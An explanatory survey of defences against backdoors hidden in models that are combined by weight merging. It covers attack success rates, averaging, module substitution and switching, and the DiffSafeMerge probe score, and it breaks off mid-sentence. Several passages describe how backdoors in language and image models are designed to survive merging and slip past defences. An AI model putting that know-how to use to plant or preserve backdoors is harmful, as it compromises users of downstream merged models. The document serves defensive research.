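# Defending merged models against backdoors when the trigger is unknown

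## Model merging, backdoors and what the defender knows

Model merging combines several neural networks into one, without further training, by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Someone takes a few models that other people have adapted to particular tasks and adds up their weights in chosen proportions. The merged network can often do all of those tasks. The original models often come from public repositories, and an uploader can hide a backdoor in a model, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a pattern the uploader chose. Merging can carry that behaviour into the finished network. The person merging normally doesn't know what the pattern looks like, what it sets off, or which model contains the backdoor.

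### The arithmetic of a merge

A merge starts from a common ancestor. A developer trains a large general model, and others fine-tune it, which means that they train it a little further on examples of a narrower job. Write θ0 for the weights of the ancestor, the reference, and θi for the weights of the i-th fine-tuned model, a source. Subtracting one from the other gives the source's task vector, Δi = θi − θ0, which records how far fine-tuning moved each weight. The merge adds scaled task vectors back onto the reference:

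θ = θ0 + Σ αi Δi

The coefficients αi set how much each source contributes to the merge. In the simplest case, they are non-negative and sum to 1. In *DiffSafeMerge*, a defence for image-generating models, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use "intended merge" to mean the model produced with the user's chosen coefficients and no defence.

Suppose two sources are merged with coefficients of 0.5 each, and a particular weight is 1.0 in the reference, 1.4 in the first source and 0.8 in the second. The task vectors hold +0.4 and −0.2 at that position, so the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, which is the average of 1.4 and 0.8. The reference cancels out whenever the coefficients sum to 1. Several defences rely on the fact that it contributes again when one coefficient is lowered without raising another. For example, if the second source's coefficient is cut to zero, the merged weight becomes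 1.2, halfway between the first source and the reference.

Merging arbitrary models is not feasible, so *Model Merging* (2026) uses 27 language models from Hugging Face that were all fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. Even models with a shared base can merge badly. *MergeBench* (2025) points to CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but lose a good deal of performance when merged.

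### Who merges, and why

Model merging appeals to people mainly because it takes little computing power. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that people have used for thousands of merges. The user writes a short settings file naming the sources, the method and the coefficients. The tool loads only the weights it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop with no graphics processor. In a demonstration, the developers merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Linear interpolation produced a model that beat both source models on all six benchmarks they reported. The gain was small on US medical licensing questions, where the merged model scored 39.1, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 48.4, against 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat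 model.

A merged model also takes no more compute to run than any one of its sources, whereas an ensemble has to run all of them and pool the answers, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Merges have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Image generation has a similar culture, with sites such as Civitai hosting community-made versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. Still, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes and other derivatives with a single parent.

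### Backdoors, triggers and targets

The trigger is the input pattern that activates a backdoor, and the target is the output the model then produces. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph and the target a class such as "stop sign". Without the patch, the backdoored model classifies photographs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

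The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. If the target is "stop sign" and the model gives that label to 980 of 1,000 triggered images, the ASR is 98%. A clean classifier can score slightly above zero because it sometimes misclassifies an image as the target class.

### Image classifiers built on CLIP

Much of the early work on backdoors in merging used classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, the model embeds the image and the name of every candidate class, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Developers usually fine-tune only the image encoder and leave the text encoder frozen. This suits merging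 because the user can average the image encoders, then switch the merged model from classifying flowers to classifying traffic signs by changing the list of class names.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, used this setting for the first backdoor attack aimed specifically at merging. They merged six CLIP classifiers, one of them compromised, with five merging methods. The simplest, task arithmetic, gives every source a fixed coefficient of 0.3. They also tested four older attacks designed for unmerged models. Those attacks reached 89 to 100% ASR in the compromised source alone. After merging, three of the four never exceeded 9%, and the fourth peaked at 28% (above the 20% maximum given in the paper's introduction). Merging weakens the backdoor because it multiplies the compromised task vector by a small coefficient.

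BadMerging's backdoor survived merging. When the target class belonged to the compromised source's own task, the merged model's ASR ranged from 96.7% to nearly 100% across the five methods. The attack also worked on tasks that other people had contributed. In one test, the compromised source was a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday images, and the target was "stop sign", a class from someone else's traffic-sign task. The merged model classified other traffic signs as stop signs between 93% and 99% of the time when they carried the trigger, depending on the method. Average accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. Under task arithmetic, it was 76.5% for a merge of clean sources and 76.4% for the compromised merge, compared with 59.1% for CLIP before any fine-tuning. Adding benign sources weakened the attack only slightly, with the ASR on the compromised source's own task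 falling from 100% with two sources to 92.5% with eight.

Attacks not designed for merging can also survive it. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) backdoored two of six CLIP source models with an attack designed for vision transformers (the type of network inside these image encoders) rather than for merging. Under the best merging method they tried, the ASR stayed above 70% on the two affected tasks and above 35% averaged over all six. It also rose on a task whose own source model was clean. Dilution therefore protects some merges but not others, and a user who does not know the trigger cannot tell which kind they have.

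### Diffusion models, denoising loss and FID

Diffusion models generate images. During training, the developer mixes random noise into a real image and the model learns to predict the noise. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t (no relation to the merge coefficients) shrinks as t grows, so that later steps contain less picture and more noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise bit by bit, over 1,000 steps in the tests of DiffSafeMerge. Those tests used unconditional models, which take no text prompt and simply produce more images like the ones they trained on: small photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 collection, or celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ. With no prompt to tamper with, the attacker puts the trigger into the noisy starting input, and the target is one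 specific picture. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the mean squared difference between the generated image and the target picture falls below 0.05.

An unconditional model has no correct answers to score, so the defender measures clean quality during the merge by denoising loss instead of accuracy. To compute it, the defender adds known noise to clean images, has the model predict that noise, and averages the squared error over images, steps and draws of noise. A low loss means that the model still performs the task it was trained for. The calculation needs no labels and uses only eight images for the CIFAR-10 merges and four for the faces.

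The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures the images that actually come out. The evaluator passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features. FID is the distance between the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

In this formula, r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical feature statistics score zero. For scale, a model made by averaging two clean CIFAR-10 models scored about 50 in the DiffSafeMerge tests, but FID varies with sample size and preprocessing, so scores are comparable only within one set-up. Computing FID requires hundreds of finished images, so Zhang and colleagues use it only to grade the merged model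 afterwards and use denoising loss to guide the defence.

### The defender's position

*DiffSafeMerge*, by Zhang and colleagues, also gives the fullest account of what a defender can and cannot do. It describes an automated service that takes models from public repositories or from several contributors and returns a single merged model. The service can read every weight of every source model, and it has its own copy of the reference, the intended coefficients and the handful of clean images. It does not know the trigger, the target, the type of attack or how many sources are backdoored. A defence that degrades clean merges would do harm in what may well be the most common case, where none of the sources is backdoored.

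We assume that the attacker may control one or more sources and may know the reference, the merging rule and the defence. They cannot alter the service's copy of the reference, its clean images or its computation. We consider only backdoors in the weights, not malicious code hidden in a model file.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the defender does not know whether any source model contains a backdoor, or where in the weights it would be. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) likewise assumes that nobody knows which task vectors are malicious, but it also requires the defence to work for all merge coefficients from 0 to 1.

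The trusted reference is the assumption I would expect to give most trouble in practice.

A company that trained its own base model has no difficulty here. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. According to *modelDNA* (2026), its field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, and more than 60% of models document no parent. A curator with a clean reference may still be wrong about whether a given source came from it, and the task vector then does not measure what fine-tuning changed.

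### Why not simply look for the trigger?

A common way to check a single suspect classifier is trigger reconstruction. The defender searches for a small input pattern that pushes the model towards one fixed class, repeats the search for every class, and suspects a backdoor if one class is unusually easy to reach. Merging undermines this search. A defender who checked the CIFAR-100 source model from the BadMerging tests against its own hundred classes would never try "stop sign", which comes from another contributor's task. Unconditional diffusion models have no list of classes to search, and the target could be any image.

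Existing methods for reconstructing triggers in diffusion models generally start from one checkpoint that someone already suspects. A merging service would have to repeat the work for every source and every family of attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore rule out both trigger reconstruction and manual inspection of each source as too slow for the service they have in mind. They also forbid retraining the sources.

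Manual inspection looks hopeless at the scale of a public repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports more than 100,000 new models a month on Hugging Face, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. The case against trigger reconstruction is weaker. Zhang and colleagues don't say how much time their service has available, and their own defence took about 16 minutes of GPU time per merge on average. Someone merging two models for a year of use could run a much longer check. The exclusion applies to one kind of service and does not show that an audit is impossible.

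### May the defender reject a source?

The most debatable rule in *DiffSafeMerge* is that once a merge job is under way, the service must include every source in some form, even one that looks suspicious.

There are decent reasons for this. A score computed without knowledge of the attack will sometimes flag a clean model. If the sources come from companies pooling their work, which is one of the supply routes BadMerging considers, excluding a partner because of such a score amounts to an accusation that nobody can back up. Dropping a source can also mean losing a skill. In a six-task merge, for example, no other source supplies what the traffic-sign model learned. Replacements may be hard to find. *MergeBench* reports that good open models are easy to find for mathematics and code but scarce in areas such as multilingual work, and that picking reliable ones takes substantial manual effort.

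But a hobbyist has no such obligation and can try another model. The imagined service also screens models before merging and rejects some, and nothing technical prevents it from sending a suspicious one back to that stage. Zhang and colleagues assume the obligation and name no service that has it. Their experiments also give little reason for it, because both sources in each merge generate the same kind of image, so dropping one would lose no distinct skill.

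The rule is therefore plausible for automated merges in which each contributor brings something the others lack, but much less so for an individual choosing among interchangeable downloads. For that individual, leaving out the suspect source is a fair baseline for judging more sophisticated defences, although it still requires knowing which source to suspect.

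## Defences that average or swap modules

A user who can't tell which source to leave out can still weaken a backdoor by adding other models to the merge. In a plain average of N sources, every task vector gets a coefficient of 1/N, so a backdoor in only one source enters the merged model at 1/N of its original size, an effect called dilution. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the compromised source, and the method takes little work beyond finding the extra models.

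### How averaging weakens a backdoor

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. When the trigger appears, a working backdoor raises the target class's score above that of the correct class. Averaging shrinks this increase, and once it is small enough, the correct class scores highest again, even though traces of the backdoor remain in the weights. A backdoor that raised the target's score far above the correct class's can lose some of that increase and still work.

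Averaging shrinks useful skills too, unless the sources share them. As a simplification, suppose that N sources all learned the same skill s and that one of them also learned a backdoor b. Their task vectors average to

(1/N)(N·s + b) = s + b/N

Averaging suits merges of models that all do the same task, because the shared skill keeps its full strength while a backdoor in one of the N models falls to 1/N of its strength. If six models each learned a different task, averaging would shrink every skill to a sixth of its strength along with the backdoor.

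Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They made one clean version and five backdoored ones, each with a different kind of trigger, and averaged them in several combinations. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
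|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to a label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column gives a rough floor for any defence, since even a clean model's ASR isn't zero. The six-model average came close to that floor, with a mean ASR of 23.1% against 18.4% for the clean model, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

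Merging with four backdoored models also helped more than merging with one clean model. Each backdoor was present in only one of the five models, so the other four diluted it as well as clean models might have. A user can therefore merge untrusted models, as long as their backdoors differ.

On three other datasets, averaging six models cut the mean ASR from 91.0% to 2.8% for classifying news topics, from 98.9% to 26.5% for judging whether a sentence answers a question, and from 96.8% to 50.5% for spotting offensive tweets. The figure for tweets is 8.1 points above the 42.4% scored by a clean model. The results also held for larger language models, with the ASR of the rare-word attack on film reviews falling to 7% for Llama 2 7B and 5% for Mistral 7B.

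Averaging a backdoored model with just one clean model is sometimes enough. Arora and colleagues did this with language models from a backdoor-detection competition, and the share of triggered cases that produced a malicious string fell from 98.5% to 2%. The number of models needed depends on the backdoor, so a user who knows nothing about the backdoor can't tell how many to average.

### When dilution is not enough

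The choice of partner can matter as much as the number. Arora and colleagues also averaged the backdoored film-review models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews:

- With a partner trained on reviews from the film site IMDB, the rare-word attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With one trained on Amazon reviews, it succeeded 78.0% of the time.
- For the inserted-sentence attack, the same two partners gave 99.4% and 23.9%.
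- With two partners, the rare-word ASR ranged from 22.3% to 53.8%, and with three it was 13.1%.

Using more partners consistently helped, but a user with only one could see anything from a large improvement to none. The method gives the user no way to determine which has happened.

Training time also matters. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and its clean partner for only three, the attack success rate after averaging was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. Attackers control how long their own model trains, so they could exploit this without knowing anything about the other sources. Averaging all six models made the result much less sensitive to training time.

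An attacker who expects merging can design a backdoor to survive it. The BadMerging backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.5% in a merge of eight source models, and experiments from 2026 likewise find that backdoors designed for merging keep a high ASR when a user averages two or three models. However, some backdoored diffusion merges in the DiffSafeMerge tests were harmless even without a defence.

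Yang and colleagues named the two failures in their six-task merge of CLIP classifiers. Backdoor succession means that a source's backdoor survives into the merged model. In their merge, ASR was above 70% on the two backdoored tasks, RESISC45 (aerial images) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Backdoor transfer means that the backdoor also affects tasks whose own source was clean. The clean sources in this merge were for handwritten digits, cars, house numbers and textures.

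Newer merging methods raised the merged model's accuracy, sometimes to the level of the individual source models, but they did not improve backdoor removal to the same extent.

Transfer occurred on the house-number task. Yang and colleagues attribute it to weights that all the tasks use. If an attacker changes those weights, the changes affect the merged model on every task. The explanation is reasonable, but merging also introduces ordinary errors, and some inputs will be misclassified as the target class by chance. Comparing the result with a merge of six clean sources would separate the two effects.

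Yang and colleagues responded by learning masks that reset suspicious weights to the reference's values. Other researchers have tried replacing whole modules instead.

### Guided module substitution

In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who has one suspect model and a single proxy model trained for a similar task. They tested this with the language model RoBERTa-large, using a suspect model trained on film reviews and a proxy trained on IMDB. Averaging the two worked poorly, leaving the ASR between 56% and 84% across four attacks. TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, left it between 89% and 100%. Tong and colleagues suggest that merging methods are designed to preserve what every source model learned, so they keep the backdoor as if it were another task.

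Their alternative, guided module substitution, replaces some of the suspect model's modules with the proxy's. In a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, each layer has six modules, each a weight matrix. Four belong to attention, which moves information between words, and two belong to the feed-forward network, which processes each word's representation separately. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 modules. Each could come from either model, so there are 2^144 combinations, far too many to try.

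The search therefore needs a signal that separates harmful modules from useful ones. Tong and colleagues get it from the suspect model's training data, or from a sample as small as 1% of it. They pick examples at random and treat them as clean, assuming that poisoned examples are a minority. They treat the examples on which the suspect model is most confident as poisoned, because backdoored models tend to give poisoned inputs unusually high confidence. A candidate model scores well if it reduces attack success on the presumed poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on the presumed clean ones. A weight, normally 0.4, sets the balance, with higher values favouring accuracy over backdoor removal.

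The search has three steps:

1. Replace all six modules in every layer with the proxy's.
2. Try restoring the suspect model's version of one module type across the selected layers, or of one entire layer, and keep whichever change gives the best score.
3. Repeat until further changes stop helping or nothing remains to restore, then return the best model found along the way.

The search starts from the proxy's modules, so the suspect model's backdoor is gone from the outset. It then tries to recover the suspect model's accuracy. For RoBERTa-large, the search takes about four minutes on one graphics processor.

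On film reviews, the ASR fell to 4.5% for rare-word triggers, 1.9% for an inserted sentence, 9.7% for synonyms and 10.4% for sentence structure. All four figures are close to or below those of a clean model. Accuracy dropped from about 96% to about 92%. When the suspect model was clean, accuracy hardly changed (95.9% before and 95.8% after), which matters for a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

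On the film reviews, substitution was only about two or three points more accurate than discarding the suspect model and using the IMDB proxy alone, which scored 89.1% with an ASR between 4.3% and 13.7%. The gain was much larger for news topics, where the proxy alone was only 70.2% accurate and the repaired models reached between 90.4% and 92.6%. Substitution is therefore worthwhile when the suspect model contains useful knowledge that the proxy lacks.

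The repair also held up fairly well against an attacker who could train the model again, which Tong and colleagues tested by fine-tuning repaired models on a small amount of the original poisoned data. The averaged model's ASR rose from 84.4% to 98.2%, while the substituted model's rose from 3.8% to 11.9%. A model that had never contained a backdoor went from 4.1% to 9.5% after the same fine-tuning.

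### Can the proxy be untrusted?

Tong and colleagues say that the proxy can contain a backdoor, as long as it differs from the one in the suspect model. They repaired a model with a rare-word backdoor using a proxy with a sentence-structure backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 4.5%. A proxy with the same kind of attack but different trigger words gave an ASR of about 7%. When both models had the same attack and the same trigger, the ASR stayed at 100%.

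However, these figures appear to cover only the suspect model's trigger. The results table lists the sentence-structure proxy at 7.9% before substitution, whereas a model with that backdoor scores about 97% on its own trigger. In the reverse test, the table lists a rare-word proxy at 17.1%, although it would score about 100% on its own trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoored proxy can remove another model's backdoor, but not that the repaired model is free of the proxy's own backdoor.

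A backdoor in the proxy could survive the search. The search starts with every module taken from the proxy, and its examples of poisoned data come from the suspect model's training set, so the score would not penalise a backdoor that responds to a different trigger. A defender should assume that the method needs a trusted proxy until someone has tested it against both triggers.

Some defenders can meet the data requirement because the examples don't all have to be clean. On news topics, the method still worked when 70% of the supposedly clean examples were poisoned, but failed at 80%. A company that trained a model on unverified data and later became suspicious would therefore have the data it needs. A merging service that downloads finished models usually wouldn't have their training data, but it might reuse a substitution pattern found on another model. Tong and colleagues tested this by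 applying their rare-word pattern to the other attacks. For film reviews, this gave an ASR of 22.3% on the synonym attack, compared with 9.7% with a dedicated search.

### Module switching

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) remove the need for training data. They also build a model from modules of several sources, but the network's architecture alone determines which source each module comes from.

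Module swapping is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut through several modules. Different attackers are unlikely to build their shortcuts in the same places, so if neighbouring modules come from different sources, each shortcut should lose some of the parts it needs.

A network with two layers and no other operations shows how this could work. The reference computes W2·W1·x, where W1 and W2 are its two layers and x is the input. Fine-tuning source i adds a small change to each layer, Δ1i and Δ2i. Multiplying out, and ignoring the tiny product of the two changes, gives the part of the output that fine-tuning added:

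Bi = W2·Δ1i + Δ2i·W1

Li and colleagues treat Bi as the backdoor. Averaging sources i and j gives ½Bi + ½Bj, which is half of each backdoor. Taking the first layer from i and the second from j gives

Bij = W2·Δ1i + Δ2j·W1

Switching modules between backdoored models i and j joins one piece of i's backdoor to one piece of j's, and the opposite switch gives a second model, Bji. Li and colleagues add up the distances between a model's output and the outputs of its two parents. They prove that this total for the averaged model can't exceed the mean of the totals for the two switched models, so at least one switched model is at least as far from the backdoored parents as the averaged model is.

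A switched model can be far from a backdoored model and still be unsafe. The formulas also show that Bij + Bji = Bi + Bj, so the two switched models together contain everything the parents did. Li and colleagues use this identity to argue that switching preserves usefulness overall, but it applies equally to the backdoors. Switching separates the pieces of a backdoor without shrinking them, so it breaks a backdoor that needs both pieces. A backdoor that sits entirely in one layer passes intact to one of the switched models, and the defender has to choose the other.

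### Finding a pattern and choosing a model

For a real transformer, Li and colleagues score each possible pattern with five rules. Under the first three, a pattern loses points when connected modules come from the same source, whether within a layer, in consecutive layers, or further apart along skip connections, which carry information past intermediate steps. The skip-connection penalty halves with each extra layer of distance. A pattern also loses points for using one source more than another and gains points for variety between layers.

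An evolutionary search looks for a high-scoring pattern. It starts with random patterns, makes small changes to the better ones and discards the worst, repeating for two million generations. With two sources, the search takes 2.6 hours on an ordinary processor. The defender needs to run it only once per architecture because the score uses no weights or data. Li and colleagues reused a pattern found for RoBERTa-large on two other language models with the same structure.

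A pattern specifies which modules must come from different sources, but not which source takes which role, so two sources give two candidate models. To choose between them, the defender needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class. For each class, the defender adjusts a random input until a model assigns it to that class, then compares the model's internal features for this input with those for clean examples of other classes. The defender does this for each source and for their average, and treats the class with the largest total difference as the suspected target. The defender then picks the candidate whose features on clean examples are furthest from the averaged model's features for that class.

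This resembles the class-by-class trigger search, which fails when the target class belongs to someone else's task. That failure is less of a problem here because all the sources do the same task with the same classes.

An attacker who knows the pattern could try to hide the backdoor in modules that will stay together. Li and colleagues suggest rerunning the search from a different random start. Three patterns found this way matched at only 10 of 144 positions, and when an attacker targeted one pattern, the others still worked.

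### Results with two, three and four models

When a clean film-review model was paired with one containing a rare-word backdoor, the ASR was 12.2% with switching and 39.3% with averaging. The gap was larger when a clean news model was paired with one containing an inserted-sentence backdoor, with an ASR of 16.6% for switching and 56.6% for averaging. When both film-review models were backdoored, one with rare words and the other with synonyms, the mean ASR over the two triggers was 40.4% with switching and 62.2% with averaging.

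Li and colleagues report thirty such two-model merges of RoBERTa-large, ten on each of three text datasets. Switching beat averaging in 24 of them. The mean attack success rate across all thirty was 37% for switching and 44% for averaging, so even the better method leaves a rate far too high for a user who needs the backdoor gone. In the worst case for switching, a clean news model merged with one carrying a sentence-structure backdoor, the attack success rate was 48.0% with switching and 36.4% with averaging.

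The quality of the pattern also makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues stopped the search early, the resulting pattern left an ASR of 39.4%, no better than averaging, compared with 12.2% from the full search on the same merge. One comparison can't show how closely the rule-based score tracks security in general.

With three backdoored models, switching loses most of its advantage over averaging. Across four combinations of film-review models, averaging left an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.2% to 20.7%, and switching left 8.7% to 18.1%. Someone who can find three suitable models may reasonably decide that averaging is enough.

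Averaging in more models does not weaken backdoors further when the added models duplicate backdoors already in the merge. Li and colleagues merged four models containing only two distinct backdoors, and averaging gave the same attack success rate (ASR) as it had with two models. For rare-word and inserted-sentence backdoors, the ASR was 31.9% with averaging and 20.5% with module switching. For rare-word and synonym backdoors, switching reduced it from 62.2% to 55.7%.

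Switching also worked on image classifiers, although averaging alone was often enough. Many two-model merges for CIFAR-10 already had an ASR near the 10% of a clean model. In a harder pairing, switching cut the ASR from 39.5% to 18.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, switching was sometimes about four points less accurate than averaging.

### What each method asks of the defender

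| | Averaging | Guided substitution | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two at least, often three to six in practice | One suspect model and one proxy | Two or more |
| Data | None | A sample of the suspect model's training data, which may be poisoned | 20 to 50 clean examples per class |
| Trusted model | Not needed if the backdoors differ | Advisable, because the proxy's own backdoor could enter | Not needed, though results are often better with a clean partner |
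| Preparation | None | A search for each suspect model | One long search per architecture |

Xuanli He and Qiongkai Xu co-authored all three studies, which use many of the same datasets and attacks. This overlap makes the results easier to compare, but it also means the studies aren't independent confirmation of one another.

For the merging service described earlier, averaging is the easiest to adopt because it needs no data. Guided substitution requires training data that the service doesn't have. Module switching suits the service better than guided substitution, but its selection step needs a list of classes, which an unconditional diffusion model lacks. Li and colleagues tested it only on classifiers and leave generative models to future work.

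All three methods also assume that the models do similar jobs. Tong and colleagues say explicitly that only the suspect model's task matters and that the proxy's other abilities can be lost. A user combining a flower classifier with a traffic-sign classifier wants to keep both skills, and swapping their modules could destroy either. Even when the tasks match, substitution and switching ignore the coefficients of the intended merge. A user who asked for 70% of one source and 30% of another would get a model in which each module comes entirely from one of them.

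## Scoring each source's blocks with fixed probes

A user who wants 70% of one source and 30% of another needs a defence that starts from that merge and changes only the parts that look dangerous. DiffSafeMerge, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to find those parts by dividing the network into blocks, which are named groups of layers, and giving each source's contribution to each block a risk between 0 and 1. Two sources with ten blocks each would have 20 risks. It then shrinks the riskiest contributions toward the reference.

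Zhang and colleagues call the score R3S (Ratio-Scanned Stress-Safe). They hypothesize that a backdoored block should react more strongly to a disturbed input than to a clean one, and that its reaction should keep the same direction when its source's share of the merge changes. Useful blocks may also react strongly, but removing one should make the model worse at denoising clean images.

### The four kinds of probe

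A probe is a disturbed input that the defender makes without knowing the trigger. It has the same form as the mixture of image and noise used in training, except that slightly altered noise, ε̃, takes the place of ε:

x̃_t = √ᾱ_t · x0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̃

The alteration is one of four types: noise, patch, mask overlay or texture. The defender fixes all the probes in advance. The paper's supplement gives their strength but not their exact patterns, such as the size and position of the patch, so anyone reproducing the score would have to choose these details.

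All four families have the same energy, meaning that the total size of the alteration is always a tenth of the size of the original noise:

‖ε̃ − ε‖ = 0.1 · ‖ε‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An alteration spread evenly over all of them changes each by about 0.1, while one of the same length confined to an 8 × 8 patch changes each number in the patch by about 0.4. If the lengths weren't matched, one family could cause the biggest reactions just because its probes were the strongest.

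The defender applies the probes at three denoising steps, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the range used in training. Attackers put the trigger into the starting noise, but in the three attacks that An, Chou and colleagues (2023) studied in *Elijah*, a defence for single diffusion models, the trigger shifts the model's behaviour at every step between that noise and the finished image. A backdoor of this kind should therefore leave signs throughout denoising.

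### Removing one block from the merge

To measure what a source contributes to a block, the defender compares two models. One is the full merge. The other is identical except that it lacks that source's contribution to that block:

θ(k) = θ0 + Σ αj(k) Δj

θ−i,g(k) = θ(k) − αi(k) Δi(g)

In these formulas, k labels the merge ratio and Δi(g) is the part of source i's task vector that lies in block g. Removing a source's contribution leaves the block in the network, with the reference's weights and whatever the other sources add. In the earlier example, a single weight was 1.0 in the reference, 1.4 in the first source, 0.8 in the second and 1.1 in the half-and-half merge. Removing the first source's contribution would change the merged weight to 0.9.

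With two sources, the defender repeats the comparison at three ratios, 75:25, 50:50 and 25:75, which Zhang and colleagues call ratio paths. They use several ratios because a source's effect can depend on its weight, so a test at the intended ratio alone could miss it. With more sources, each of the three settings gives one path per source.

Both models then process the same clean input and the same probe. On the clean input, the difference between their noise predictions is the clean response, d. On the probe, the difference contains this ordinary effect plus anything the disturbance added, so the defender subtracts d and keeps the remainder, the residual e:

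d = (full merge on clean input) − (merge without the block on clean input)

e = (full merge on probe) − (merge without the block on probe) − d

If the block shifts the prediction by the same amount with and without the disturbance, the residual is zero.

Running these comparisons inside the merge has an advantage over testing each source alone. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that sources that are harmless alone can form a working backdoor when merged, and that detectors applied before merging miss it. All three R3S ratios include both sources, so a backdoor that needs both is present during the test. Removing either source's piece should disable it, and the residual could reveal the change if a probe had triggered the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did not test R3S on such an attack, so nobody knows how well this works in practice.

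Removing one block at a time can also fail to reveal a backdoor. If two blocks can each carry it, the backdoor still works after either one is removed, so neither block seems to matter much. The same problem could arise when two sources have the same backdoor.

The procedure needs many runs of the network. With two sources and ten blocks, it compares 21 models, which are the full merge and 20 versions that each lack one source's contribution to one block. Each model processes one clean input and four probes at every combination of three steps and three ratios, which makes 945 runs for every small batch of images. Four sources would need 7,380 runs, because the numbers of ratios and removals both grow.

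### Amplification and stability

Amplification compares the size of the residual with the size of the clean response:

A = lower quartile of log(1 + MSE(e) / MSE(d))

MSE is the mean of the squared values. The logarithm keeps a few huge ratios from dominating. A block with no residual has an amplification of 0, and a block whose residual is as large as its clean response has an amplification of log 2, or about 0.69.

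As a rough benchmark, if a block's effect changed in proportion to its input, a disturbance a tenth the size of the noise would leave a residual about a tenth the size of the clean response. The ratio of their squares would be about 0.01, and the amplification would be roughly the same, so a value around 1 would be a strong reaction. R3S sets no threshold for amplification and uses it only to compare blocks with one another.

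Because amplification is a ratio, a block that does almost nothing can still score highly. With a mean squared residual of 0.0004 and a clean response of 0.0001, the score is log 5, or about 1.61. With a residual of 0.04, a hundred times larger, and a clean response of 0.02, the score is only 1.10. Using a ratio may help find dormant backdoors, which are supposed to do little on clean inputs, but it can also raise the score of a harmless block that fine-tuning barely changed.

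The lower quartile prevents a single unusually high result from making a block look dangerous. With one batch of images, three steps and three ratios, there are nine results for each probe family, and the defender takes the third lowest. At least seven of the nine must be high for the block to get a high amplification. If a backdoor reacts at two ratios but not at the third, three of the nine results are low, and so is the amplification. Trying several ratios can therefore confirm a reaction that appears in almost all the results, but it is poor at finding one that depends on the source's weight, which is the reason for trying several.

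Stability measures whether the residual keeps its direction as the ratio changes. For each ratio, the defender averages the residuals over images and steps to get ē, then takes the cosine of the angle between these averages. The cosine is 1 when two averages point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

S = the largest value of max(0, cos(ē_k, ē_l)) over all pairs of ratios k and l

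This test is lenient because it counts only the best-agreeing pair out of the three possible pairs of ratios. A block can have a stability close to 1 even if its residual points in the opposite direction at the third ratio.

The product of the two measurements, H = A × S, is large only when a block's reaction is both strong and consistent. Consistency is a plausible sign of a backdoor because an active backdoor should push many different inputs toward the attacker's one target picture. But clean blocks may be just as consistent. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, doubling a source's share roughly doubles its effect without changing its direction. A clean block would then also have a cosine near 1, as long as the defender uses the same images and noise at each ratio. Stability may therefore filter out random fluctuations better than it separates backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning.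 In one ablation, the defence stopped the attack just as well without the stability term.

### Sparing the blocks that clean images need

A patch may cause larger reactions than a texture in every block, so the defender first puts the four probe families on a common scale. Within each family, the defender takes the median product over all source–block pairs and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. The scaled score is

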